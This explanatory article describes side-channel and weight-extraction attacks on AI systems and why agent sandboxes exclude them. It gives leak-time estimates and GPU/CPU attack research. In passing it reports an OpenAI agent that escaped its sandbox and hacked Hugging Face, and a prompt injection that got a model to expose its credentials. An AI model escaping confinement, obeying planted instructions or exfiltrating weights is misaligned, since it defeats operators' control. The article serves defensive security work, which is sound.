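# Side-Channel and Model-Weight Extraction Attacks on AI Systems, and Why Software Sandboxes Usually Exclude Them

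## What a sandbox confines, and what side channels and weight extraction are

A side-channel attack learns a secret from the by-products of a computation, such as the time it takes, the power it draws or the radio waves it gives off. Model-weight extraction recovers the numbers inside a trained AI model, either from such by-products or by sending the model questions and working backwards from its answers. Developers use software sandboxes to confine AI agents, and the documentation for these sandboxes often lists both attacks among those the sandbox does not cover.

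An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and open network connections on a developer's laptop or a company server. It may do damage by mistake, or because somebody has planted instructions in a web page that it reads, so the developer runs it in a sandbox. If the sandbox's documentation places side channels and weight extraction out of scope, the developer has to decide whether that matters for the machine and the model at hand. Capsem's *Security Model*, which describes a tool that runs agents inside Linux virtual machines, lists hardware side-channel attacks among the things the tool does not defend against. It does not list weight extraction there or among the things the tool does defend against, so a reader with a model to protect has to work out whether the tool defends against it.

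### Models, weights and inference servers

A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its architecture, which is the type, order and size of its layers. For example, a layer that turns three input numbers into two output numbers multiplies the inputs by a grid of six weights and adds up the products for each output. The architecture sets the grid's shape and its place among the layers, and the weights are the six numbers in the grid. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies fine-tune a larger base model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that may be the only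 part that is theirs.

Running a trained model on new input is called inference. The model's layers process the input one after another, mostly by matrix multiplication. A graphics processor (GPU) does this work because it can carry out many multiplications at once. The GPU is physically separate from the main processor (CPU), so the weights have to move from the CPU to the GPU before the work can start. The machine and software that hold the weights and compute the answers are called the inference server. Several tenants (customers or workloads) may share its hardware.

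An operator can encrypt weights on disk, but as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, the server must decrypt them to compute, since methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are not yet usable at this scale and speed. Confidential computing uses hardware that encrypts and isolates a workload's memory and proves to outsiders which code is running. This limits who can read the weights, but the weights are still unencrypted inside the hardware's protected boundary.

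### One file read and one network connection

A program cannot access the disk or the network directly. It must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the sandbox intercepts that call.

Suppose the agent starts a script that reads a configuration file. On an unconfined machine, the kernel checks the user's permissions and returns the contents. In gVisor, an open-source sandbox, a component called the Sentry reimplements the Linux system-call interface and intercepts the script's call before it reaches the host's kernel. Except in one special mode, the Sentry does not open host files itself. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a companion process called the Gofer manages the container's files and passes the Sentry a handle to the one it needs. The Sentry may then issue its own read to the host, but it never forwards the script's call. If the operator has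 not mapped the file's directory into the sandbox, the Gofer has no handle to pass, and the read fails. The Sentry handles other calls without involving the host. For example, when a process requests its own identification number, the Sentry returns it from a table it keeps.

Now the script tries to send what it has read to an outside address. The Sentry also has its own network code, and in the usual setup it writes the packets to a virtual network device. gVisor leaves the choice of allowed destinations to network rules that the operator sets around the container. Sandboxes made for agents tend to include such rules. Docker's *Security model* for its agent sandboxes describes a proxy on the host that carries outbound connections to the destinations that a network policy allows. The proxy also adds login credentials to web requests, so the credentials never enter the sandbox. Capsem's proxy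 also decrypts the agent's web traffic, checks each request against rules for the domain and path, and keeps a record.

Sandboxes differ in what handles the system call:

- **Operating-system rules.** The program still talks to the host's own kernel, which refuses some requests. Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS work this way. NVIDIA points out an advantage for agents: the rules sit beneath the application and cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. The weakness is that a bug in any call the rules still permit is a bug in the kernel on which the whole machine depends.
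- **An application kernel.** A separate program, such as gVisor's Sentry, plays the kernel's part. An attacker has to break the Sentry and then the host's kernel, which share no code.
- **A virtual machine.** The program gets a complete kernel of its own on virtual hardware, and a supervising program, the hypervisor, handles the few events that lead out of it. Capsem belongs here, as do Docker's agent sandboxes, which use a stripped-down form called a microVM.

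*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed sandboxes for coding agents and found that most, including those built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build, rely on operating-system rules or on a language runtime, which confines code inside the software that executes it.

The sandbox confines the agent's program and whatever that program starts. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, this way. The model that steers the agent may run on a separate inference server. The sandbox boundary applies to requests. For example, gVisor intercepts system calls and page faults (interruptions that occur when a program touches memory not yet in place), while additions, multiplications and ordinary memory reads run directly on the processor.

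### Side channels and their neighbours

A side channel is an unintended, measurable effect of a computation that carries information about the data it handles. The processor's cache is an everyday example. It is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, which the processor can read much faster from there than from main memory. Two programs can share a processor and a read-only table, for example when they load the same library. If one program looks up the table entry that corresponds to a secret digit, say the seventh, the other can then time its own reads of the entries. The seventh entry is read fastest, which reveals the digit, even though the second program has read only memory it was allowed to read.

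Real measurements are noisier than this because other activity also moves data in and out of the cache. Attackers therefore collect many traces and combine them statistically. A trace is one recording of a physical or timing signal, made while the target computes.

Adnan Siraj Rakin, who researches these attacks, distinguishes two settings in the blog Computer Architecture Today. Physical side channels, such as power draw and radio emission, are the main threat to small devices that an attacker can get hold of. They were noticed as early as 1943, when an engineer at Bell Telephone saw that an encrypting teletype produced readable spikes on an oscilloscope. Microarchitectural side channels arise in the parts of a chip that programs share, and they suit attacks in clouds where customers run code on the same hardware. An attacker whose program runs on the same chip or machine as the target is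 called co-resident. The cloud setting is more pressing for someone judging a sandbox, because a hostile agent in a sandbox on the inference server would already be co-resident with the model.

Several other attacks resemble side channels, and an exclusion that names one of them does not automatically take in the rest.

A covert channel uses the same effects as a side-channel attack, but the program holding the secret leaks it on purpose rather than by accident. For example, two programs that are forbidden to communicate can agree that a fast read means one and a slow read means zero. The sender then loads data into the cache to send a one, or leaves it out to send a zero. An agent that has legitimately read a secret and has no network access could in principle use a covert channel to pass it to a cooperating program on the same chip.

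A software exploit takes advantage of a bug. In the Dirty Cow attack, gVisor's example, a program opened a particular file and raced several threads against each other until the Linux kernel gave it control of a page of system memory. Developers stop such an attack by fixing the code. Cache timing attacks have no bug to fix, because the cache is working as designed. The Spectre attacks are a borderline case. A processor that predicts what a program will do next may briefly handle data the program should not see. It discards the result but leaves a trace in the cache that can be read through a side channel.

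Unlike a side-channel attack, which observes data, a fault attack corrupts it. The best-known form, Rowhammer, reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Sources differ on how to categorise these attacks. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, mentions Rowhammer under side channels because researchers have used it to extract models. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, a guide from a software-security foundation, treats the alteration of weights in a running system as a separate threat because it changes what the model does. If a sandbox's documentation excludes "side channels", it may therefore be unclear whether the exclusion covers corrupted weights.

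### Three routes to a model's weights

Someone who wants the weights can copy the file, observe the hardware while it computes, or query the model.

Copying the weights file is ordinary data theft, and moving it out of the system that holds it is exfiltration. If a sandboxed program shares a machine with the weights, the sandbox's file rules can hide them and its network rules can block the upload. But a sandbox around an agent can't stop a theft that happens outside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits one policy to obtain decryption access. Programs can also break out of sandboxes. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agent system that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

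An attacker who observes the hardware can infer the model's structure or weights from measurable side effects of the computation, without taking the model file. This requires an instrument near the machine or a program running on it.

Querying needs neither, only permission to ask. In the simplest case a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds a constant:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The model returns b for the input (0, 0), w₁ + b for (1, 0), and w₂ + b for (0, 1). An attacker can therefore recover the whole model with three queries and two subtractions. Deep networks have many layers with non-linear steps between them and are much harder to extract, but NIST lists this kind of algebra as one technique of model extraction. It also lists learning methods, in which the attacker uses machine learning to choose informative queries.

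NIST's formal definition of model extraction covers only submitting queries, but its list of techniques also includes side channels. A sandbox's documentation may use the term in either sense. It is safer to assume the wider sense, which is recovering a model's weights, architecture or behaviour by any means without being given the file.

How much the attacker recovers also varies. An exact copy has the same architecture and weights as the original. A functionally equivalent copy is a different model that gives the same answers on the inputs the attacker cares about. A less complete extraction recovers only coarse facts about the weights, such as how many are zero or how many bits each one occupies, and the least complete recovers only the architecture. NIST reports a proof that exact extraction is impossible. Queries cannot determine every detail of a model, because swapping two neurons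 in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every answer unchanged. Rakin argues in Computer Architecture Today that functional equivalence is the practical goal, and that coarse facts about the weights can help an attacker train towards it. The attacker may want to avoid the cost of training, or to prepare further attacks that work better with knowledge of the model's internals.

### What "out of scope" means

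A threat model specifies what a system protects, against whom, and which attacks it does not cover. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which sets rules for writing internet standards, says that a threat model serves to identify the threats that concern the designers and to rule others "explicitly out of scope". Rescorla and Korver observe that nearly every system will yield to an attacker with enough determination and resources, so claiming that a design resists every attack would overstate its security.

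Placing an attack out of scope means promising no protection against it. The attack may still be possible, even likely. The usual threat model for internet protocols assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the network and that the computers at either end are uncompromised. Computers do get compromised, but protocol designers generally set that case aside because protecting communication when the attacker controls one end is, in Rescorla and Korver's words, "extraordinarily difficult".

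Capsem's documentation excludes three kinds of attack, each for a different reason. It excludes attacks by a guest that disable only the guest because the guest is disposable, so little is lost. It excludes compromised programs on the host because they already have the privileges they would gain by attacking Capsem. It excludes hardware side channels because the operating system and firmware are supposed to deal with them. Side channels could still cause real losses, and preventing those losses depends on software that Capsem's developers do not write.

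A sandbox's scope also determines what counts as a defect. The *Security Policy* of a sandbox for coding agents on shared computing clusters defines a vulnerability as a way around a protection that the sandbox "claims to enforce". Under such a rule, a leak through an excluded channel is not a vulnerability in the product, and the developers are not obliged to fix it.

Rescorla and Korver require authors to state which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)" and ask them to describe the risk that remains for the user. Pangolin Scale's *Threat model*, for a tool that runs agents, does this for escapes through unknown flaws in the kernel or container software. It places them out of scope and gives the reason that the tool's isolation is not a hardened microVM, so an operator can tell what protection to add. An operator who reads only "side channels: out of scope" still bears the risk but doesn't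 know whether another layer has dealt with it.

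## Where the weights are, and how long they would take to leak

Even if a sandbox excludes side channels without explaining why, an operator can still work out how much the exclusion matters. That depends on which machine holds the weights, what hardware that machine shares with the agent's tools, and how long a channel of a given speed would take to leak the secret. Most installations resemble one of the four deployments below, and some combine them.

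### A hosted model reached over the network

The model's weights stay on an inference server run by the provider, while the agent's tools run elsewhere, in a sandbox without a GPU. A program called the harness connects the two. It sends the conversation to the model and passes any commands in the model's answer to the sandbox. If the answer contains a command to list files, for example, the sandbox runs it, and the harness adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the inference server.

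The documentation of several common frameworks describes this arrangement. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, assigns model calls, approvals and the record of the run to the harness, and files, commands and installed packages to the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the harness sends the sandbox a tool name and an input and gets back a string. Inspect, a framework for testing models, puts even less in the sandbox. According to *Sandboxing*, a documentation page from the UK's AI Security Institute, a tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it requests through a specific function runs in the container. The harness can therefore still reach the model's provider when the container has no network access.

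Some developers also put the harness in the sandbox. OpenAI's *Migrate a Legacy Codebase with Sandbox Agents* describes this pattern and warns that it places the harness in the same environment as the generated code. The setups in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* also run Claude Code inside the sandbox. The model still runs outside it, on Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code sends requests there, if necessary through a proxy that adds the login key.

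In this deployment the sandbox and the inference server share a network connection but no processor, cache or GPU, so a program in the sandbox can't time the server's cache. An attacker can learn only from querying the model and timing its answers. A company that hosts both the sandbox and the server should check that they run on separate machines, because GPU servers also have ordinary processor cores, and a sandbox without a GPU could be running on them.

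### A self-hosted model on the same machine

When a developer runs a downloaded model on a workstation's GPU and lets an agent use it from a sandbox on the same workstation, one machine holds the weights and runs the agent's tools. The model and the sandbox share the processor, its caches, the main memory and the disk, as well as the host's kernel if the sandbox relies on operating-system rules. Even if the sandbox has no access to the GPU, the weights pass through main memory on their way to it.

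The harness may also be on that machine. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* says the harness and the sandbox can run on one machine or separately, and gives better isolation as a reason to separate them.

The same sharing can happen on a company's servers. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* describes sandboxes for Kubernetes, which distributes containers across a group of machines. Operators can write placement rules that let unsandboxed programs run on the machines that host the sandboxes, and Google suggests doing this for trusted programs such as monitoring tools. If an operator trusts the company's inference server and writes such a rule for it, the weights could end up on the same machine as an agent's tools.

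The operator also has to ask whether the weights are secret. Anyone can download a public model, so a thief gains nothing by extracting it from a workstation. The secrets on such a machine are more likely to be an adapter, private data and the developer's credentials, and an ordinary file read may be enough to get them. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose files of API keys, cloud credentials and private keys. It makes sense to check which directories sandboxed code can read before worrying about cache attacks.

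### A sandbox with its own GPU

An agent that trains small models or processes video may need a GPU. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists outside companies that can supply the sandbox for its hosted agents, and one of them, Modal, offers GPUs on demand. The model that controls the agent still runs on Anthropic's side, and the sandbox's GPU holds whatever the agent has loaded.

If a sandbox has a whole GPU, no other tenant is computing on it at the same time. A shared GPU, though, may also be running another company's inference server and holding that company's weights in memory. Google advises against letting sandboxed containers take turns on one GPU, known as time-sharing, because the GPU does not fully isolate them from one another.

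The need for a GPU can also limit the choice of sandbox. On Google's service, gVisor supports GPUs but microVMs don't, so an operator who needs a GPU can't also have a separate guest kernel. gVisor still protects the Linux kernel when a sandbox uses a GPU, but it doesn't stop every attack on the NVIDIA driver, the software through which programs use the GPU.

Google also recommends gVisor sandboxes for inference, so the weights may be inside the sandbox. If the agent's commands run in that same sandbox, they may be able to read the weights as a file, in which case excluding side channels makes no difference.

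### An agent inside an AI developer

An AI company may let agents write training code, run experiments or repair its inference servers. The agents' tools then have legitimate access to machines that hold unreleased weights. What hardware and software they share with those weights depends on the task. A job may run on a separate test machine or in the same process as the model it measures.

What the agent is allowed to do determines which attack matters:

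- If it may read the weights, it has no use for a side channel. The operator's concern is whether it can send them out, over the network or through a covert channel.
- If it may run code on the machine but not read the weights, a side channel could get around that restriction.
- If it may do neither, its position is close to that of an agent using a hosted model, as long as it can't obtain credentials that would give it more access.

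Companies often limit the damage from stolen credentials by issuing ones that give access to only a few things. In its account of Managed Agents, Anthropic calls this an obvious mitigation, but points out that it assumes the model can't do certain things with a limited token, and that models are improving. Anthropic instead kept tokens where the sandbox can't reach them. The case for doing this is stronger inside an AI developer, where a credential may give access to the storage that holds the weights.

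### The leak-time formula

Once the operator knows what the attacker shares with the secret, a simple division gives a first estimate of how long a leak would take:

t = S / r

S is the size of the secret in bits, and r is the rate at which the channel delivers correct bits. An adapter of 20 million weights at 16 bits each has S = 3.2 × 10⁸ bits. At r = 1,000 bits a second, it would take 320,000 seconds, or 3.7 days, to leak. A model of one trillion weights at 8 bits each has S = 8 × 10¹² bits, 25,000 times as many.

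| Rate of the channel | 256-bit key | Adapter (3.2 × 10⁸ bits) | Full model (8 × 10¹² bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 bits an hour | 2.1 hours | 300 years | 7.6 million years |
| 12 bits a second | 21 seconds | 10 months | 21,000 years |
| 256 bits a second | 1 second | 2 weeks | 990 years |
| 1 kbit/s | a quarter of a second | 3.7 days | 254 years |
| 1 Gbit/s | under a microsecond | a third of a second | 2.2 hours |

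The three slowest rates come from experiments. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, 2021) reports a Spectre attack that leaked 120 bits an hour on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' scripts in one process. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 12 bits a second on the same service, with an attack that Cloudflare has since mitigated. The rate of 256 bits a second comes from VMScape, an attack described in SecurityWeek that lets a virtual machine read the memory of the host program supporting it. The last two rates are round numbers for comparison, and 1 Gbit/s is the speed of an ordinary network connection.

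Going from 120 bits an hour to 12 bits a second makes the leak 360 times faster. The full model would still take too long to leak, but the time for the adapter falls from three centuries to ten months. A slow channel therefore protects something the size of an adapter only if nobody finds a faster one.

By the same formula, an attacker would need to leak about 250,000 bits a second to take the full model within a year, roughly 20,000 times the rate that Schwarzl and Xiao's team achieved. Taking the adapter in the same time would require only about 10 bits a second.

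A year of uninterrupted access is a generous assumption, however. Cloudflare restarts its machines daily, and a paid script normally gets at most 30 seconds of processor time. Schwarzl and colleagues used a feature for long-lived scripts to keep one running for more than 20 hours. At 12 bits a second, an attacker could leak 864,000 bits in 20 hours, enough for more than 3,000 keys but less than 0.3% of the adapter.

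### Keys and passwords

The key that decrypts a file of weights is the same size however large the file is. Suppose an attacker extracts a 256-bit key through a side channel at 120 bits an hour, which takes 2.1 hours, and then downloads the encrypted one-terabyte model at 1 Gbit/s, which takes another 2.2 hours. The attacker has the full model in less than four and a half hours, whereas leaking the weights themselves through the side channel would take 7.6 million years. This works only if the attacker can reach the encrypted file and the network lets a terabyte out, so limits on outgoing traffic also help defend against side-channel attacks.

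Researchers who demonstrate these attacks tend to target small secrets of this kind. *VMScape* describes an attack that found and extracted a disk-encryption key within 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes. *Rain* (2026) describes an attack on a large commercial cloud that took 15 hours on average to leak a web server's private key from another virtual machine. *SEV-Step* (2023) used a single cache trace to recover the disk-encryption key of a virtual machine running under AMD's form of confidential computing. Schwarzl and Xiao's team took a login token from another script, having planted the token themselves to avoid touching customers' data.

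These experiments show that keys and tokens leak, but none went on to steal model weights. Whether a leak leads to the weights depends on what the key or token gives access to. A web server's private key lets an attacker impersonate the server but doesn't decrypt a file on disk. An administrator's login may be more useful to an attacker, as in the theft that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, where the thief changes one policy to gain decryption access.

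The credential also has to stay valid long enough to be used. Suppose a login token of 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, expires after an hour. At 120 bits an hour, it takes 20 hours to leak, so it expires long before the attacker has all of it. At 12 bits a second, it takes a little over three minutes. Short-lived credentials therefore protect against the slowest channels but are a weak defence against faster ones.

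This arithmetic holds only if the key is outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that agent-generated code can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment, so a key placed inside can leak in the time it takes to read a file. Anthropic had this problem in an early version of Managed Agents, which ran generated code in the same container as credentials. An attacker only had to plant instructions that got the model to read its own environment. With those credentials, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

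### Adapters

The commonest kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights alone and adds a correction to some of them. Take a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all. Instead of retraining the whole grid, the developer trains two thin grids, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and uses

W′ = W + BA

The two thin grids together hold 131,072 weights, 128 times fewer than W. Applying the method to about 150 grids the size of W in a model gives an adapter of roughly 20 million weights.

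If the base weights W are public, an attacker needs to steal only the adapter matrices B and A, as *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out for theft through radio emissions. The attacker must also know which base model the developer used. If the base model is proprietary, the adapter is of little use without it, so the attacker again has to steal the whole model.

Companies with small secret files therefore have more cause to worry about a slow channel than companies with large ones. A firm that fine-tunes a public model on its own records may have only the adapter to protect, and a channel of 1 kbit/s would leak it in less than four days. A firm with a trillion secret weights has more to lose, but the same channel would take 250 years to leak them. For that firm, the keys and accounts that control access to the file deserve attention first.

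### What the formula leaves out

Real channels introduce errors, and r includes only correct bits. Schwarzl and Xiao's team reported an average accuracy of 99.16% at up to 12 bits a second. If the errors are independent, a 256-bit key would have about two wrong bits on average and be perfect only about 12% of the time. Reading every bit three times and taking the majority raises that chance to about 95%, but cuts the rate to 4 bits a second, so the key takes 64 seconds instead of 21. The attacker can also guess which bits are wrong, because there are only 32,640 ways to flip two bits out of 256 and a wrong key fails to decrypt the file. There is no such simple check for weights, and at the same accuracy about one 16-bit weight in eight would contain at least one wrong bit.

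Published rates also tend to come from conditions that favor the attacker. The 12 bits a second came from experiments at night, on a machine whose processor was between 10% and 25% busy. A preparatory step of the attack succeeded less often when the machine was busier, so heavily loaded servers should leak more slowly, although an attacker can wait for a quiet hour.

Preparation takes time too. At VMScape's rate, a 256-bit key takes one second to transfer, but finding and extracting the disk key took up to 1,092 seconds. So t can be far too short an estimate for small secrets, although preparation adds relatively little to the time needed for a large file of weights.

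The formula can also make an attack look harder than it is, because weights don't use every pattern their bits allow. Horvath and colleagues calculate that a 16-bit weight in the first layer of one small language model carries only about 12.3 bits of information. Leaking only that much per weight would shorten the adapter's leak time by less than a quarter.

Dividing the work could shorten it much more. A busy inference service runs many copies of the same model, and an attacker with programs on N of those machines could read a different part of the weights from each:

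t = S / (N × r)

A thousand such programs, each leaking 12 bits a second, would take seven and a half hours to leak the adapter and 21 years to leak the full model. Getting a program onto each machine and working out which part of the weights it is reading might well be the harder part of the attack.

Some attacks have no fixed r to put into the formula. An attacker who measures power draw or radio emissions can recover a weight only after collecting enough traces. In the *Kraken* experiments on a small network, this took 100,000 traces or more on average with the basic method. These attacks are better measured by the number of traces needed and how long the attacker can keep an instrument in place. Extraction through the model's answers is better measured by the number of queries, since one answer can depend on many weights at once.

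Other signals reveal the model's structure without revealing any individual weight. If each type of layer leaves a recognisable pattern in a trace, an attacker can read off the order of the layers. A description of the architecture is far smaller than the weights, so it could still leak even if the weights would take millions of years.

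## What a program sharing the GPU can learn or corrupt

Attacks between programs on one GPU have mostly recovered the architecture of the target's model, or just the model's name. They matter when a sandboxed agent shares a graphics card with a local model, or when two cloud customers share a GPU. The attacker needs permission to run its own work on the GPU, which a sandboxed agent has if the operator gives the sandbox GPU access.

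### How two programs share a GPU

A GPU contains many small processors, each with its own first-level cache. The processors share a larger second-level cache and the GPU's main memory, where an inference server keeps the weights. Programs send work to an NVIDIA GPU through CUDA, the company's interface for general computing, or through a graphics interface such as OpenGL.

By default, the GPU gives each program a time slice in rotation, as Kim, Lim and colleagues explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (USENIX Security 2026). During its slice, a program has the processors to itself. The other programs stop computing, but their data stays in memory.

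Taking turns wastes capacity when each program needs only part of the GPU, so NVIDIA also offers Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several CUDA programs run at the same time. These programs compete for the second-level cache and for memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data. MPS doesn't cover graphics programs, which still take turns with the CUDA programs.

Server-grade NVIDIA GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards also support Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which physically divides a GPU into instances so that work on one should not affect work on another.

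Translation buffers are a less obvious shared part. Programs use virtual addresses, and the GPU looks up the matching physical addresses in page tables in its memory. A translation buffer stores recent look-ups so that the GPU doesn't have to repeat them. If two programs share a buffer, one program's look-ups push out the other's, which slows the other program down. In 2023, Zhang, Allen and colleagues reverse-engineered these buffers to challenge the isolation that MIG is meant to provide. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, list that work among the known covert and side channels on GPUs, so an operator shouldn't assume that a partition separates everything.

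A server may also hold several GPUs joined by fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. A large model spread across them sends data over the links as it computes. Programs on different GPUs can then compete for the same link.

### From slowdowns to layers

An attacker's program can repeatedly read the same block of GPU memory and time each read. The reads slow down when the target multiplies two large matrices, because this takes up much of the memory bandwidth, and speed up again when the target moves on to a lighter step. In the resulting trace, each layer appears as its own stretch of slow or fast reads, and bigger layers produce longer stretches.

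To find out which pattern belongs to which layer, the attacker runs known models on the same kind of GPU and records their traces. The attacker uses these traces to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns into categories, and then gives it a trace of the target. If the categories are layer types and sizes, the classifier's output describes the architecture, but if they are whole models, it can only pick the most likely match among the models it was trained on.

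A trace like this contains very little information about the values of the weights. Ordinary GPU code performs one multiplication per weight for each set of inputs, regardless of their values. Changing a weight from 0.1 to 0.7 doesn't change the amount of work, though it may slightly change the power draw.

### The first attacks, through performance counters

In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues demonstrated what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks on GPUs. Their attacker was a program without special privileges that shared an NVIDIA GPU with its target.

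Some researchers thought the precise cache attacks known from CPUs would be nearly impossible on a GPU. Thousands of threads share its small caches, so an attacker can't tell which thread caused a particular delay. GPUs also hide some of the decisions that a CPU would reveal, because when threads in a group take different branches, the GPU runs both for the whole group.

The team measured totals instead. Any program could check how much GPU memory was free, time its own operations, or read the performance counters, which count events such as memory reads and cache hits to help programmers speed up their code. With the counters, the team used one CUDA program to infer the internal structure of a neural network running in another. The network was small, and Kim and colleagues describe the result as the number of neurons in a standard benchmark program.

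NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users. Wei and colleagues got around this in *Leaky DNN* (2020), an attack between two virtual machines on one GPU. According to Kim and colleagues, the attackers reverted to an older driver that still allowed access. They then inferred hyperparameters, settings such as the number and size of a model's layers, while the other virtual machine trained a simple multilayer network and two image classifiers, ZFNet and VGG16.

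The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes *Leaky DNN* differently, as an attack on the delays that occur when a GPU switches between programs. Kim and colleagues explain that the attackers used the switching to read the counters more often, which would make the two accounts consistent.

Both attacks recovered facts about the architecture but no weights. *Leaky DNN* also showed that the fix, a restriction in the driver, does little good if the attacker can choose the driver.

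### Links between GPUs, and partitions

Giving each program its own GPU removes contention within the GPU, but the programs may still share the links between GPUs. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues used cache contention in *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) to gather information about a model on a different GPU. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) presents covert and side channels built from congestion in multi-GPU systems.

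*NVBleed* (2025) covers two generations of NVLink and finds that information leaks through delays when programs compete for a link and through the link's own counters. It reports two covert channels, two side-channel attacks across GPUs and one side-channel attack across virtual machines. The attack across virtual machines matters most to a cloud customer, because a separate GPU or virtual machine would not necessarily prevent it.

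There is less evidence on partitions. Kim and colleagues argue that MIG would stop their own attack, described next, because a program in one instance can't observe the time slices of another. The operator would still have to keep the attacker's program out of the target's instance. They rely on NVIDIA's description of MIG because the consumer GPUs in their experiments don't offer it.

### Measuring time slices

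The attack in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* exploits the scheduler that makes programs take turns on the GPU. It works without performance counters and without competing for any particular cache or memory.

Kim and colleagues first ran an empty loop on an RTX 3080 alongside another program. Loops of up to about 2 milliseconds finished without interruption, but longer ones took extra time because the GPU paused them to give the other program a turn. They concluded that a time slice lasts at most about 2 milliseconds, and found the same limit on the two other GPUs they tested.

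A loop of 2.5 milliseconds is therefore too long for one slice, and the GPU interrupts it once. The attacker measures

elapsed time = 2.5 ms + the target's slice + about 0.2 ms of overhead

If the loop takes 3.2 milliseconds, the target's slice lasted about 0.5 milliseconds. Repeating the measurement thousands of times gives a record of how long the target used the GPU in each turn. That record differs between models. VGG-13, for example, has two more layers than VGG-11, and its repeating pattern covers more measurements.

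The team trained a classifier on 20 image-recognition models, then had it identify which of them another program was training. They repeated the experiment on an RTX 2080 Ti (Turing generation), an RTX 3080 (Ampere) and an RTX 4090 (Ada Lovelace). The average F1 score, which combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with how often it recognises each model, was 94.4%. Random guessing would score about 5%. Training the target on images the attacker had never used made almost no difference.

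Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. With one to three extra programs running, the score averaged about 86% if the attacker had prepared under the same load. If the load had changed since then, it averaged about 68% and fell to 50% in the worst case.

This attack can only identify a known model. It would mislabel a design outside the list of 20 as one of the 20, and a company that fine-tunes a public model may not mind others knowing which one it used. The experiments tested training, which repeats the same steps many times and so gives the attacker many chances, whereas an inference server handles requests of varying length. Kim and colleagues say they found a new source of leakage rather than a more powerful attack.

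On a workstation, the GPU may handle data more sensitive than the model. The same method identified, with about 92% accuracy, which of 200 websites Chrome was displaying, and Naghibijouybari's team had earlier inferred the timing of keystrokes in a password box. A sandboxed agent with GPU access could in principle do the same to the developer running it.

### A leak of zeros from Intel processors

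Some hardware does take longer to process certain values than others. Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) speed up matrix multiplication on recent server processors, so companies can run models without a GPU. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to GPUThor, showed that AMX works faster when the matrices contain zeros. On a Xeon Gold 5420+, a program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when no values were zero, 45,953 when half were and 38,747 when all were. The team suspects that AMX skips some of the work for zeros to save time and power.

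The attacker in this experiment sent inputs to a model on the same server and timed the answers. Changing an input from zero to another number slows the answer only if the weight it is multiplied by isn't zero, because a zero weight makes the product zero either way. The time for one answer depends on many weights, so the attacker sent random patterns of zeros and non-zeros, compared each with its opposite, and kept the slower of the two when the gap was large enough. Inputs multiplied by non-zero weights were more often non-zero in the patterns the attacker kept.

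After 50 minutes, the team had identified which of 64 weights were zero, with no mistakes, a rate of 76.8 bits an hour. At that rate, mapping the zeros would take about 30 years for the 20-million-weight adapter described earlier and about 1.5 million years for a model with a trillion weights.

The map also doesn't give the values of the nonzero weights, and the network in the experiment had only one layer. In a deeper network, an attacker who controls the first layer's inputs doesn't directly control the inputs to later layers. Coarse information such as a map of zeros can still help someone train a copy, especially if the developer has set many weights to zero to make the model cheaper to run.

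The leak persisted when the team fixed the processor's frequency, and they argue that running the model in an SGX enclave, Intel's form of protected memory, would not stop it. Rounding the model's answers or adding noise to them doesn't help either, because the attacker ignores their content. The differences were large only when AMX had been idle, so the team proposes keeping it active, which uses 2.6% to 12.3% more power.

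Processors without AMX have leaked model structure through their caches. Mohammadi and colleagues cite *Deep Cache* and *Cache Telepathy*, in which attackers reconstructed image-recognition networks on shared CPUs by watching which parts of a common mathematics library the target used. Code in a sandbox without a GPU may therefore still be able to learn the architecture of a model running on the same CPU.

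### Memory that a GPU does not clear

Some GPU flaws also let an attacker read the target's data directly instead of inferring it. A running program keeps intermediate results in small, fast memories on the chip. If the GPU doesn't clear that memory before the next program uses it, that program can read whatever is left.

Sorensen and Khlaaf described such a flaw in *LeftoverLocals: Listening to LLM Responses Through Leaked GPU Local Memory* (2024). Ten years earlier, Lee and colleagues had used similar weaknesses in GPUs to steal web pages that a browser had drawn.

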